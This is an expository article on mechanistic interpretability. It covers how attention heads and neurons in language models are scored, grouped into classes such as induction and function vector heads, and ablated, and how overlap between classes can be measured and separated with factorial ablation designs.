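# Attributing model behaviour to overlapping classes of attention heads and neurons

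## Attention heads, neurons and the scores that sort them into classes

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by working out what its internal parts compute. In a language model, those parts are mainly attention heads and neurons. Pythia 6.9B, a research model with 6.9 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads and many more neurons. Because there are so many of these components, which can be altered one at a time, researchers sort them into classes by role, disable a class, and attribute to it whatever behaviour suffers. This inference is less reliable when the same component belongs to two classes, because disabling one class also disables part of the other.

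One well-studied case is in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or a piece of one) and attends to the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Crosbie and Shutova (2025) made a similar claim in the title of *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, credited a different class, now known as function vector (FV) heads, with carrying a compact description of the task from the examples to the answer. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which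 Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed each class in turn from 12 models. Removing either class did more harm than removing random heads, and in five of the models some heads belonged to both classes.

Suppose two classes of twenty attention heads have three heads in common. Removing either class also removes those three. If the shared heads produce the whole effect, both classes look responsible, and the other thirty-four heads are wrongly credited. If the shared heads contribute nothing, the two classes contribute separately. Removing each class separately is not enough to distinguish these cases.

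### The residual stream and what adds to it

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Layers do not replace this vector. They add to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the stream at the last token after layer ℓ is

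h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where each a is the output of one of the layer's J attention heads and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block that holds the neurons.

An attention head moves information from one token to another. It multiplies the vector of each available token j by a matrix to get a "value" v(j). It then takes a weighted average of these values, using weights that sum to one and make up the head's attention pattern. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it writes, so two heads can have the same attention pattern and write different things.

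*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation, but in work on transformers the word normally means one hidden unit of an MLP. Such a neuron computes a single number from the token's vector, and the MLP adds the neuron's fixed output vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

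Contributions to the stream therefore add up exactly, but their effects on the answer generally do not, because every later layer responds to the sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, works through what happens when one adds a vector v to the stream partway up. Each later layer receives a changed input and responds non-linearly, mostly because of the MLPs and the normalisation steps that rescale the stream, so the later stream is not the old one plus v. The loss from disabling two heads together may thus be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate losses. If the effects did add up, one could measure each head once and sum the results for any class, even when classes overlap.

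### Ablation, patching and logit attribution

Ablation means replacing a component's output with some uninformative value and running the model again. For a set of components S, the ablation effect v(S) is the performance the model loses when researchers ablate everything in S. What counts as uninformative is less obvious than it sounds, and three answers are common:

| Method | What replaces the component's output |
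|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a dataset |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another, randomly drawn input |

Zero ablation is the easiest to implement, but a head may never have output exactly zero during training. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation "slightly more principled", since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resampling uses only values that the component actually produces. Its results can differ from those of mean ablation because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different activations.

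*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage caused by replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream. Only deletion measures what the component was contributing. To estimate it more closely, Li and Janson use the single constant that hurts performance least. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because any such replacement is a mixture of constants and performs no better on average than the best constant in it.

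Li and Janson tried this on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the effect under the best constant was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under the mean. So most of the damage measured by the standard methods was spoofing. The ranking of components also changed. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that from counterfactual ablation, which inserts the component's output on a matched prompt with other names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for the mean and 0.907 for the best constant. These figures come from one small model and one task, but they give good reason to distrust an attribution that rests on zero ablation alone. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation, and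 their findings held when they switched to zeros or to the output of another randomly chosen head.

Activation patching is related to ablation but more targeted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, the model processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored clean one. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer is a city.

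Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Patching from clean into corrupted shows whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching from corrupted into clean shows whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both inputs, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either input is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone has no visible effect.

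Direct logit attribution requires no intervention. A model's last step computes a logit, or unnormalised score, for every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the normalised final residual stream with that token's vector. Because the stream is a sum, the logit splits into one term per component, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives versions for heads, MLP blocks and single neurons. The method makes one approximation, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains. The final normalisation divides by the spread of the whole stream, which depends on every component, but the method holds this divisor fixed at its observed value.

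*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied sentence classification with invented labels in models of three to four billion parameters. The component terms summed to within 0.05 nats (units of natural logarithm) of the model's own answer logit. No single head contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a total of 1.3 nats required at least seven heads. This is much of the reason for studying classes of components rather than individual ones. The method misses a head's indirect effects, which occur when the head changes what later layers compute.

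### From scores to classes

To form a class, researchers choose a score, compute it for every component, rank the components and keep the top few per cent. Yin and Steinhardt keep the top 2% on each of their two scores, which is about twenty heads in Pythia 6.9B but only one of the 48 heads in Pythia 70M. Todd and colleagues keep 10 heads for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 7B and 100 for Llama 2 70B, roughly in proportion to the number of heads in each model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) follows the same approach in newer models, keeping 16 heads for Qwen3 4B and 80 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but ranks the heads separately for each task. Zhang and Nanda instead use a statistical threshold, counting a head as detected when its patching effect is two standard deviations from the mean.

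None of these cut-offs corresponds to a known boundary inside the model. Olsson and colleagues note that their measurements of induction behaviour form a continuum, though a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. A head just below a cut-off is excluded from the class but may do nearly the same work as one just above it. Two classes can therefore have correlated scores even if they share no members.

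What a score measures also matters. Some scores are computed from a head's attention pattern and show where the head takes information from. Others measure the causal effect on the output of intervening on the head. Scores based on direct logit attribution measure how much a head contributes directly to the answer's logit, but don't test what happens when the head is removed.

Scores meant to find the same class of heads can select heads with very different effects on the model. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) compares two scores for finding heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the relevant passage does not contain the answer word for word. An established score favours heads whose most-attended token matches the token the model generates. The paper's new score multiplies a head's attention by how much the head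 writes in the direction of the right answer, and compares the relevant passage with the rest of the text. On Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads by the new score reduced word overlap with the reference answer from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 by the established score reduced it to 0.292.

Not all of that gap comes from the difference between reading and writing. When Gema and colleagues kept their comparison between passage and background but scored heads by attention alone, intervening on the top 50 heads lowered quality to 0.148. On the largest Gemma model they tested, the heads chosen this way did more damage than those chosen by the full score. Attention is a decent proxy in some models and a poor one in others, which is a reason to check any class defined by attention with an intervention.

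### The induction score and the FV score

The two classes in the opening case come from one score of each kind. For the induction score, Yin and Steinhardt draw 50 random tokens, r(1) to r(50), and repeat the sequence once. While the model processes the second copy of token r(i), an induction head should attend to r(i+1), the token that came next the first time. The score adds up the attention a head pays to these positions:

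induction score = Σ attention from the second r(i) to the first r(i+1), for i = 1 to 50

Dividing by the total attention keeps the score between 0 and 1, and the score is then averaged over 1,000 random sequences. Random tokens rule out help from ordinary grammar or word associations.

Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by two properties: it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the logit of the attended token. The induction score measures only the first property, so a head could score high without copying anything.

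The FV score is causal, and Todd and colleagues devised it. Take a task such as producing antonyms, and a set of prompts that each contain several correct input–output pairs followed by a new input. The first step is to average a head's output at the last token over all these prompts. Next, shuffle the outputs among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task and the model tends to fail. Then run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by its task average. The score is the gain in the probability of the right answer y:

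FV score = P(y | shuffled prompt, head set to its task average) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

averaged over prompts and tasks. This is patching from clean into corrupted, so a high score means that the head's average output helps restore the task. It does not mean that the model fails without the head. Summing the average outputs of the top heads gives the function vector itself, and its effect is large. Across six tasks, adding it to GPT-J raised accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples at all.

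Under this definition, an FV head's average output over one task's prompts is what restores that task. Mean ablation with this average therefore leaves the task information in place, and the head will appear to have no effect. The average has to cover many tasks to obscure that information.

The scores also differ in how closely they relate to the behaviour being studied. The FV score selects heads that raise the probability of correct answers on few-shot tasks, while the induction score is computed on random tokens that contain no task. This gives FV heads an advantage when the two classes are compared on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt limit this advantage by computing FV scores on 26 tasks and measuring the damage from ablation on 19 others.

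### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues distinguished two quantities that are both called "in-context learning". One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt measure it on 19 evaluation tasks with 100 prompts each, and every prompt gives ten examples and then a query.

The other measure, the token-loss difference, involves no task. It is the model's loss (its prediction error) on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. Language models generally predict late tokens better than early ones because they have more context, and a higher value means the model benefits more from that context. Olsson and colleagues used the same two positions with the opposite sign and called the result the in-context learning score. They acknowledged that the positions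 were somewhat arbitrary, though other choices did not change their conclusions. They preferred this measure because it is more general than any list of tasks, but accepted that it does not isolate specific behaviours.

There is no strong reason to expect the two measures to change together. Late tokens are presumably easy to predict in part because names and phrases recur, and induction heads are suited to copying them, whereas translating a new word after ten translated pairs gives a model nothing to copy. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two head classes affect the two measures differently, so an attribution of "in-context learning" to either class is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

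## How classes come to overlap, and how overlap is measured

Two classes can share members for different reasons. A shared head may do two jobs, or one job that both scores detect. It may also belong to one class only because the researcher chose a generous cut-off. The number of shared heads does not distinguish these cases.

### Sources of overlap

Some heads behave differently in different settings. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B by FV score separately for three prompt formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple choice. Three heads ranked in the top ten in every format, but their outputs for the same concept, such as antonyms, were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

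Overlap can also come from how heads are scored. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Cho and Inoue wanted to separate heads that help a model recognise the set of possible labels from heads that help it choose the right one. An older method scores recognition by how much a head raises the logits of all the labels, and choice by how much it raises the logit of the correct label. But a head that raises every label's logit also raises the correct one's, so the method selected largely the same heads for both. The overlap shrank when Yang, Cho and Inoue scored choice by how much a head raises the correct label's logit relative to those of the other labels. Retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the prompt, may present a similar problem. *HeadMem* (2026) found that its retrieval score correlates with the induction score across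 all heads. In Llama and Mistral models, the heads it selected tend as a group to show the induction attention pattern.

Conversely, classes with the same name may share few members. Of the top eight retrieval heads that *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) found in Llama 3.1 8B, none were in the top eight by one earlier retrieval score, and three were in the top eight by another. When *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) rescored the heads of GPT-2 small, only two of the four heads that earlier work had labelled induction heads kept the label.

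A head's role may also change from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the established retrieval test separately at each token. A head passes if the token it attends to most matches the one generated. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads passed at an average step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads passed at least once. A fixed list of the 20 best heads on average therefore omits most of the heads that ever pass. Roles change during training as well. Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads develop into FV heads, so a head that belongs to both classes may be in transition.

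### Shared members and the Jaccard coefficient

The simplest measure is the percentage of one class's members that also belong to the other:

share of B = |A ∩ B| / |B|

*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) used this ratio for language-specific neurons, those that matter mainly for one language. The ratio depends on which class is in the denominator. In Llama 3.1, according to *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Dutch and Afrikaans share 250 such neurons. These make up 76.5% of the Dutch set but 59.0% of the larger Afrikaans set.

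The Jaccard coefficient avoids the choice by dividing by all the members of either class:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard coefficient runs from 0 for classes with no shared members to 1 for identical classes, and is about 0.50 for Dutch and Afrikaans. Its values look low to readers used to percentages, because two classes of equal size that share a third of their members have a coefficient of only 0.2. The coefficient is symmetric, so it does not reveal whether a small class lies almost entirely inside a large one.

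The coefficient can mislead when the sets being compared differ in size. Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each token with the fixed top 20 and found average coefficients between 0.18 and 0.46 in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, extending the fixed list to 100 heads lowered the coefficient from 0.35 to 0.12. With about 13 active heads per token, the coefficient for a list of 100 can average at most about 0.13, and only if every active head is on the list. The drop to 0.12 therefore suggests that most active heads are on the longer list, although Lin and colleagues took it as confirmation that most remain outside it.

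In practice, even two attempts to find the same class give a coefficient below 1. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeated one head selection with three random seeds. The resulting sets contained six to eight heads, with pairwise coefficients of 6/9, 5/9 and 6/7. A coefficient of 0.6 between two supposedly different classes could therefore be about as high as the selection method allows.

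### Chance baselines and concept vector heads

Any two random sets will share some members if they are large enough. If each contains k per cent of the components, the expected Jaccard coefficient in a large model is about

J(chance) ≈ k / (200 − k)

This gives a chance value of 0.010 at 2%, 0.015 at 3%, 0.026 at 5% and 0.053 at 10%. *Translation Heads* (2026) compared the top 5% of heads for identifying the target language with the top 5% for carrying the meaning across. The coefficients were typically below 0.2, and the paper describes the sets as "mostly disjoint". That fairly describes their membership, but a coefficient of 0.2 would be almost eight times the chance value of 0.026.

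For a count of shared heads, the expected number is K²/N, where K is the size of each class and N the number of heads in the model. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of sharing at least x heads by chance:

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(K, t) · C(N − K, K − t) / C(N, K), for t = x to K

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Two classes of twenty in a model with 1,024 heads should share 0.4 heads on average. Sharing three, as in the opening example, has a probability of about 0.006. An overlap that looks minor as a percentage can therefore be very unlikely to be accidental.

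Opiełka and colleagues applied this test to FV heads and a class they call concept vector heads. To find the concept vector heads, they ran 1,050 prompts covering seven concepts in three formats, and measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scores high if its outputs are more alike when two prompts share a concept, whatever their format. The score involves no intervention, so it measures what a head represents, not what it causes. When each class was limited to its top ten heads or fewer, the two classes shared at most one head in any of four models. The table shows how the count rose at looser cut-offs, with the chance values K²/N in brackets.

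| Model (number of heads) | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 50 | Shared in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (1,024) | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (784) | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B (5,120) | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (5,120) | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap grows from 5% of each class to 28% when each class contains 100 heads. We would expect about ten of those 28 shared heads by chance. The overlap is still clearly larger than chance, so the two scores are related. But it is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because most FV scores are close to zero and the top 100 by that score probably includes many heads with hardly any measurable effect.

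Opiełka and colleagues also checked whether the separation arose from patching within a single format. In Llama 3.1 70B, they inserted head outputs from prompts in one format into prompts in another, for all six combinations. In each case, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the top five FV heads and none of the top five concept vector heads. This supports their conclusion that the strongest members of the two classes differ in function.

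The chance values in the table are too low because the formula assumes that the heads in a class could be anywhere in the model, whereas FV heads and concept vector heads occur in similar layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 heads, and two classes of twenty heads both lie within the same eight layers. Only 256 heads are then available, and the expected overlap is 1.6 heads instead of 0.4. A layer-matched baseline accounts for this by shuffling head labels only within each layer, so that every random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the real one.

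Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used both baselines to compare the heads most involved in agreeing with a user's false claim with those most involved in judging statements true or false. In 12 models the classes shared 40% to 87% of their members, and the overlap remained significant in all eight checkpoints tested with layer matching. But in controls with unrelated tasks, about sentiment and topic, the overlap was already four to seven times the chance value, so some heads evidently rank high on many tasks. To show that two classes have a specific connection, a researcher therefore has to find more overlap than unrelated tasks produce, not just more than chance.

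### Correlations and symbolic induction heads

A rank correlation uses all the components, including those below the cut-off, which counts of shared members ignore. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the components' ranks on the two scores. Kendall's τ is the proportion of component pairs that have the same order on both scores, minus the proportion that have opposite orders.

These measures have the reverse weakness, because they give the 900th head as much weight as the ninth. Where a score has a long tail of heads near zero, the order within the tail is mostly noise. Suppose that two scores each rank the same 1,000 heads, and that each class consists of the top 20 heads on one score. If the scores agree on the top 20 but order the other 980 independently, Spearman's ρ is only about 0.06, although the classes are identical. If the rankings are the same except that the top 20 and the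 next 20 trade places, ρ is above 0.999, although the classes have no heads in common. A common influence on the tail, such as depth in the network, can also produce a high correlation that has little to do with the top heads.

*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports rank-biased overlap alongside Kendall's τ. Rank-biased overlap compares two rankings of heads at every depth, from the top down, and gives each depth 10% less weight than the one before. A linear correlation of the raw scores also gives more influence to heads with extreme scores, but so much that a few of them can determine the result.

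It matters how a correlation is interpreted in the case of symbolic induction heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identified these heads in Llama 3 70B. The prompts contain two triples of arbitrary tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model has to complete a third. The researchers took a head's output at the last token of a prompt with one pattern and inserted it into a prompt with the other. A head scores high if this moves the model towards the answer that fits the first prompt's pattern. Such heads seem to predict which role in the pattern comes next, A or B, and later heads seem to find the token that fills the role.

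The new symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.13 with the induction score and 0.82 with the FV score. The researchers concluded that symbolic induction heads don't overlap with ordinary induction heads and are essentially the same as FV heads. The correlations alone don't establish either conclusion, because two scores can correlate weakly over all heads and still share several top-scoring heads, or correlate strongly and share fairly few. Some of the difference between the two correlations may also come from the method, since the researchers computed the FV and symbolic induction scores, but not the induction score, by patching heads on the ABA and ABB tasks.

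### Percentiles, and heads for demonstrations and instructions

Another way to measure overlap is to check where the members of one class rank on the other class's score. Yang, Cho and Inoue found that the top 10% of induction heads rank on average in roughly the top 20% for task recognition, which is their term for recognising the possible labels. On the score for choosing the right label, the same induction heads ranked at around the top 50%, as expected by chance. This measure captures heads that narrowly miss the cutoff for the second class, which a count of shared members leaves out. But an average can hide a wide spread, and a percentile doesn't measure the size of a head's effect, so on a score with a long tail, a head in the top 20% may still do almost nothing.

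For a very small class, it is better to list the ranks. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examined 192 heads of Gemma 4 31B and found the five whose ablation did the most damage across four tasks. Four of them ranked 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st on a score for copying text, and the fifth ranked 114th. The probability that four random heads would all fall in the top 38 is 0.0013. This probability rose to 0.013 after a correction for choosing among three scores and three cut-offs. Anyone who tries several scores and reports the best match needs this kind of correction.

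In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the FV score from worked examples to written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Instead of shuffled examples, they used prompts that replaced the real instruction with unrelated text or an instruction for another task. One of their measures of overlap was the number of heads that ranked in the top 20 for both examples and instructions. There were seven such heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and four in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

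Davidson and colleagues describe the classes as mostly distinct, and the low Jaccard coefficients (0.21 and 0.11) support this. But only 0.6 and 0.4 shared heads would be expected by chance, so the observed overlap is ten to twelve times higher than chance. The relation between the classes is also asymmetric, which the Jaccard coefficient cannot show because it is a symmetric measure. When the researchers built function vectors from the heads of one class and the activations produced by the other kind of prompt, accuracy mostly fell less with instruction heads and demonstration activations than with demonstration heads and instruction activations.

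The cross-scores also suggest a connection between the classes. In the base Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction heads had an effect of 0.0029 on the demonstration score, about a fifth of the demonstration heads' effect but nearly 7,000 times that of the median head. Much of this effect may come from the seven shared heads. Finding out whether the classes are related beyond those heads would require the same measurement for only the instruction heads that are not shared.

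### Neurons selected for languages

With neurons, the definition of the score can almost rule out shared members. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) measured how active each MLP neuron was on English, code, Spanish and Chinese text in three models. They divided a neuron's activity on each domain by its total over all four to get that domain's share, then assigned to each domain the 2% of neurons with the highest share for it. No two sets had a Jaccard coefficient above 0.0029, well below the 0.010 expected by chance. A neuron's shares sum to one, so a neuron with a very high share for Chinese cannot also have one for code.

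Ablation confirmed that the sets differ in function, at least for the four domains. Setting a domain's neurons to zero raised the model's loss on that domain by 1.8 to 3.4 nats more, averaged over domains, than zeroing a random set of the same size, and barely changed its loss on the other domains. But removing the code neurons also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. Comparing the sets could not have revealed this second role, because mathematics was not one of the four domains.

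Neuron sets can have similar effects even when they have no members in common. In *Language Unalignability* (2026), the set for Yami, a language of Taiwan, shared essentially no neurons with a control set, yet the control set performed competitively. The paper rules out shared neurons as the explanation. Its sets for Filipino and for a group of five Austronesian languages did overlap, with a Jaccard coefficient of 0.336 averaged over nine models, as expected because the group includes Filipino.

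### Correlated scores without shared members

Researchers can misattribute an effect to one class even when it shares few or no members with another. In the example of 1,000 heads in which the top 20 and the next 20 trade places, the classes share no heads that could be set aside, but ablating the first class removes the heads ranked 21st to 40th on the second score. If those heads have nearly the same function as the second class, the damage will look like evidence for the first class's role when it is partly due to the loss of the second's. The same can happen when two classes share a few members and a researcher ablates only the members exclusive to one. Whether it does depends on how high those members score on the other measure, and on how much those scores translate into an effect on the model.

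## Removing classes separately, without their shared members, and together

When two classes A and B overlap, their members fall into three regions: a, the components only in A; b, those only in B; and s, those in both. To find out what each region contributes, a researcher can ablate every combination of the three and measure the loss each time. This is a full factorial design, and it requires eight runs, including one of the intact model.

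### An invented example

The table gives invented figures for the accuracy a model loses on a few-shot task, in percentage points.

| Ablated regions | What this removes | Loss v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 0 |
| a | the exclusive part of A | 2 |
| b | the exclusive part of B | 10 |
| s | the shared members | 8 |
| a and b | both exclusive parts | 18 |
| a and s | all of class A | 12 |
| b and s | all of class B | 22 |
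| a, b and s | both classes | 29 |

Ablating all of A lowers the score by 12 points. This is the relevant figure for someone who wants to suppress the behaviour by disabling A, but it does not show that the components specific to A matter, because the ablation also removes the shared members.

The exclusion effect of A is the loss from ablating region a alone, which is 2 points. It shows whether A contains anything the model needs while B is intact. The added effect of A is the further loss from ablating A when B is already ablated, which is 29 − 22 = 7 points. It shows whether A can still support some of the behaviour without B. The added effect also concerns only region a, because ablating B has already removed the shared members.

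For B, the three figures are 22, 10 and 17. The two added effects differ by 10 points, as do the two total effects. These gaps are equal for any pair of classes, because each added effect is the joint loss minus the other class's total effect. Added effects therefore cannot reverse a ranking based on separate ablation, whereas exclusion effects can. The exclusion and added effects also do not set limits on what region a contributes. With b removed but the shared members intact, ablating a causes a loss of 18 − 10 = 8 points, more than either its exclusion effect or its added effect.

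Ablating A, then B, then both takes fewer runs and gives losses of 12, 22 and 29. Calculating each region's loss from these three numbers requires assuming that the regions' effects add up, which gives 7 for a, 17 for b and 5 for s. The measured losses are 2, 10 and 8, so the assumption makes the shared members look less important than the exclusive part of A, when their loss is four times as large.

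The interaction between two sets x and y measures how far their effects are from adding up:

I(x, y) = v(x and y together) − v(x) − v(y)

In the example, the interaction is 6 between a and b, 2 between a and s, and 4 between b and s. The formula requires sets that share no members. Applying it to the whole classes gives 29 − 12 − 22 = −5, although every pair of regions has a positive interaction, because the sum of 12 and 22 counts the loss from the shared members twice. Adding back that loss of 8 gives 3, the interaction between a and b when s is already removed. If a researcher ablates two overlapping classes together and finds less damage than the sum of the separate losses, the overlap alone may explain it.

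Three overlapping classes can form up to seven regions, which makes 128 combinations to run. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study of software for coding agents, notes that ablating one component at a time cannot separate a component's own effect from its interactions. The study had four components and based its design on eight of the sixteen combinations, chosen to keep each component's own effect separate from interactions between pairs. Such a design cannot distinguish some of the interactions from each other. With only three regions, halving the number of runs would mix each region's own effect with an interaction, so it is better to run all eight.

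### Backup, chains and the sign of an interaction

Two simple circuits show what the sign of an interaction can mean. In a backup circuit, either of two parts can produce the behaviour alone. In a chain, one part feeds the other, and both are required for the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour adds 30 points of accuracy.

| Circuit | Loss without x | Loss without y | Loss without both | Interaction |
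|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| Separate contributions | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Chain | 30 | 30 | 30 | −30 |

When one class backs up another, removing both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because removing the first has no visible effect until the second is also removed. When the classes form a chain, removing both does less damage than the sum, because removing the first already stops the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases OR and AND gates in their patching example. In transformers, they expect OR gates among parallel backup heads and AND gates where a later head depends on an earlier one. Backup occurs in the indirect object circuit, where *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that removing a group of heads and its backups together caused a loss almost twice the sum of their separate losses. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also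 found that separate losses in this circuit do not predict joint ones.

The signs reverse when a researcher starts from a corrupted run and restores components, since restoring one part of a chain has no effect without the other. This affects automated searches that test components in turn and permanently discard those that seem not to matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that such a search, if it restores components, finds only one part of a chain. By the same logic, a search that ablates components finds only one part of a backup pair. Ablating the first part changes nothing, so the search discards it, and the second part then appears solely responsible for the behaviour.

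Two heads may also be able to replace each other on some prompts (redundancy) but depend on each other in other prompts (synergy), so their average interaction could be close to zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore looks at redundancy and synergy separately for each pair of heads.

The word "redundancy" can confuse readers because researchers use it for two opposite results. Some mean backup, where joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages. Others mean that joint damage falls short of that sum, reasoning that the two contributions must overlap. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines a transformer that classifies sprays of particles, uses the second meaning. In the pair of first-layer heads it describes as the most strongly redundant, zeroing each head separately lowered the logit difference by 2.244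 in total, while zeroing both together lowered it by only 0.732. The larger of the two separate losses must have been at least 1.122, half the total, so zeroing both heads did less damage than zeroing the more important one alone. Neither a backup circuit nor a chain can produce this result. Zeroing the other head must have undone some of the damage, perhaps because each head's output normally offsets part of the other's.

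### Floors, thresholds and noise

Interactions can also come from the way researchers measure performance. Accuracy has a floor, either at zero or at the level of guessing. Suppose a model is 40 points above its floor and two unrelated sets of heads each account for 30 points. Ablating both can lower accuracy by at most 40 points, so the interaction is −20, as if the two sets formed a chain. If the separate losses add up to more than the largest possible loss, a negative interaction is inevitable and gives no information about the circuit.

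A threshold measure, such as whether the model's answer changes, can make two unrelated sets of components look like backups for each other. If the right answer leads by a wide margin, ablating either set may leave it in the lead, while ablating both changes the answer. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), ablating 21 heads of Qwen-VL 7B changed the model's answer on many questions where an image conflicted with prior knowledge. For 85.5% of those questions, no single-head ablation changed the answer. The paper treats this percentage as a measure of redundancy, but ablating single heads did reduce the logit margin, by 0.2 to 1.7, so many small, separate contributions could explain it without any backup. In PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounts for 60.3% of the group's effect, the percentage was 35.3%.

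Interactions are also harder to measure precisely than losses. An interaction in accuracy is calculated from four measured accuracies, those of the intact model, the two separate ablations and the joint ablation. With 1,000 independent prompts per run and accuracies near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points for each accuracy and about 3.2 points for the interaction, so the 2-point interaction between a and s in the invented example would be undetectable. Using the same prompts in every run usually reduces the interaction's standard error, because differences in difficulty between prompts then cancel out.

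### The limits of exclusion

Ablating only the members exclusive to a class is an obvious way to handle shared members, and Yin and Steinhardt used it to compare induction heads with FV heads. It takes only one run per class, but a small effect has several possible explanations.

Excluding shared members may remove the strongest members of a class from the test, because a head that ranks near the top on both scores is shared. In the invented example, removing the shared members lowers performance by 8 points, and removing the members that belong only to A lowers it by 2. If the shared members are also the clearest examples of class A, the 2-point drop shows only that the model can do without the weaker ones.

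Exclusion also depends on a cut-off, because heads just below the cut-off for class B can stay in the exclusive part of A. There may be many of these heads when the two scores are correlated. A researcher can apply a looser cut-off for exclusion than for membership, for example by dropping from A every head in the top 5% on B's score. This removes more of the correlated heads but leaves less of A to test, so repeating the experiment at several cut-offs is worthwhile.

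Excluding shared members also makes the sets smaller. If a class of 10 heads and a class of 40 share three heads, excluding them removes 30% of the first class and 7.5% of the second. Some of the fall in the first class's effect may reflect its smaller size. Filling the gaps with the next-ranked heads restores the size but brings in heads with lower scores. The alternative is to keep the smaller sets and compare each with random sets of the same size.

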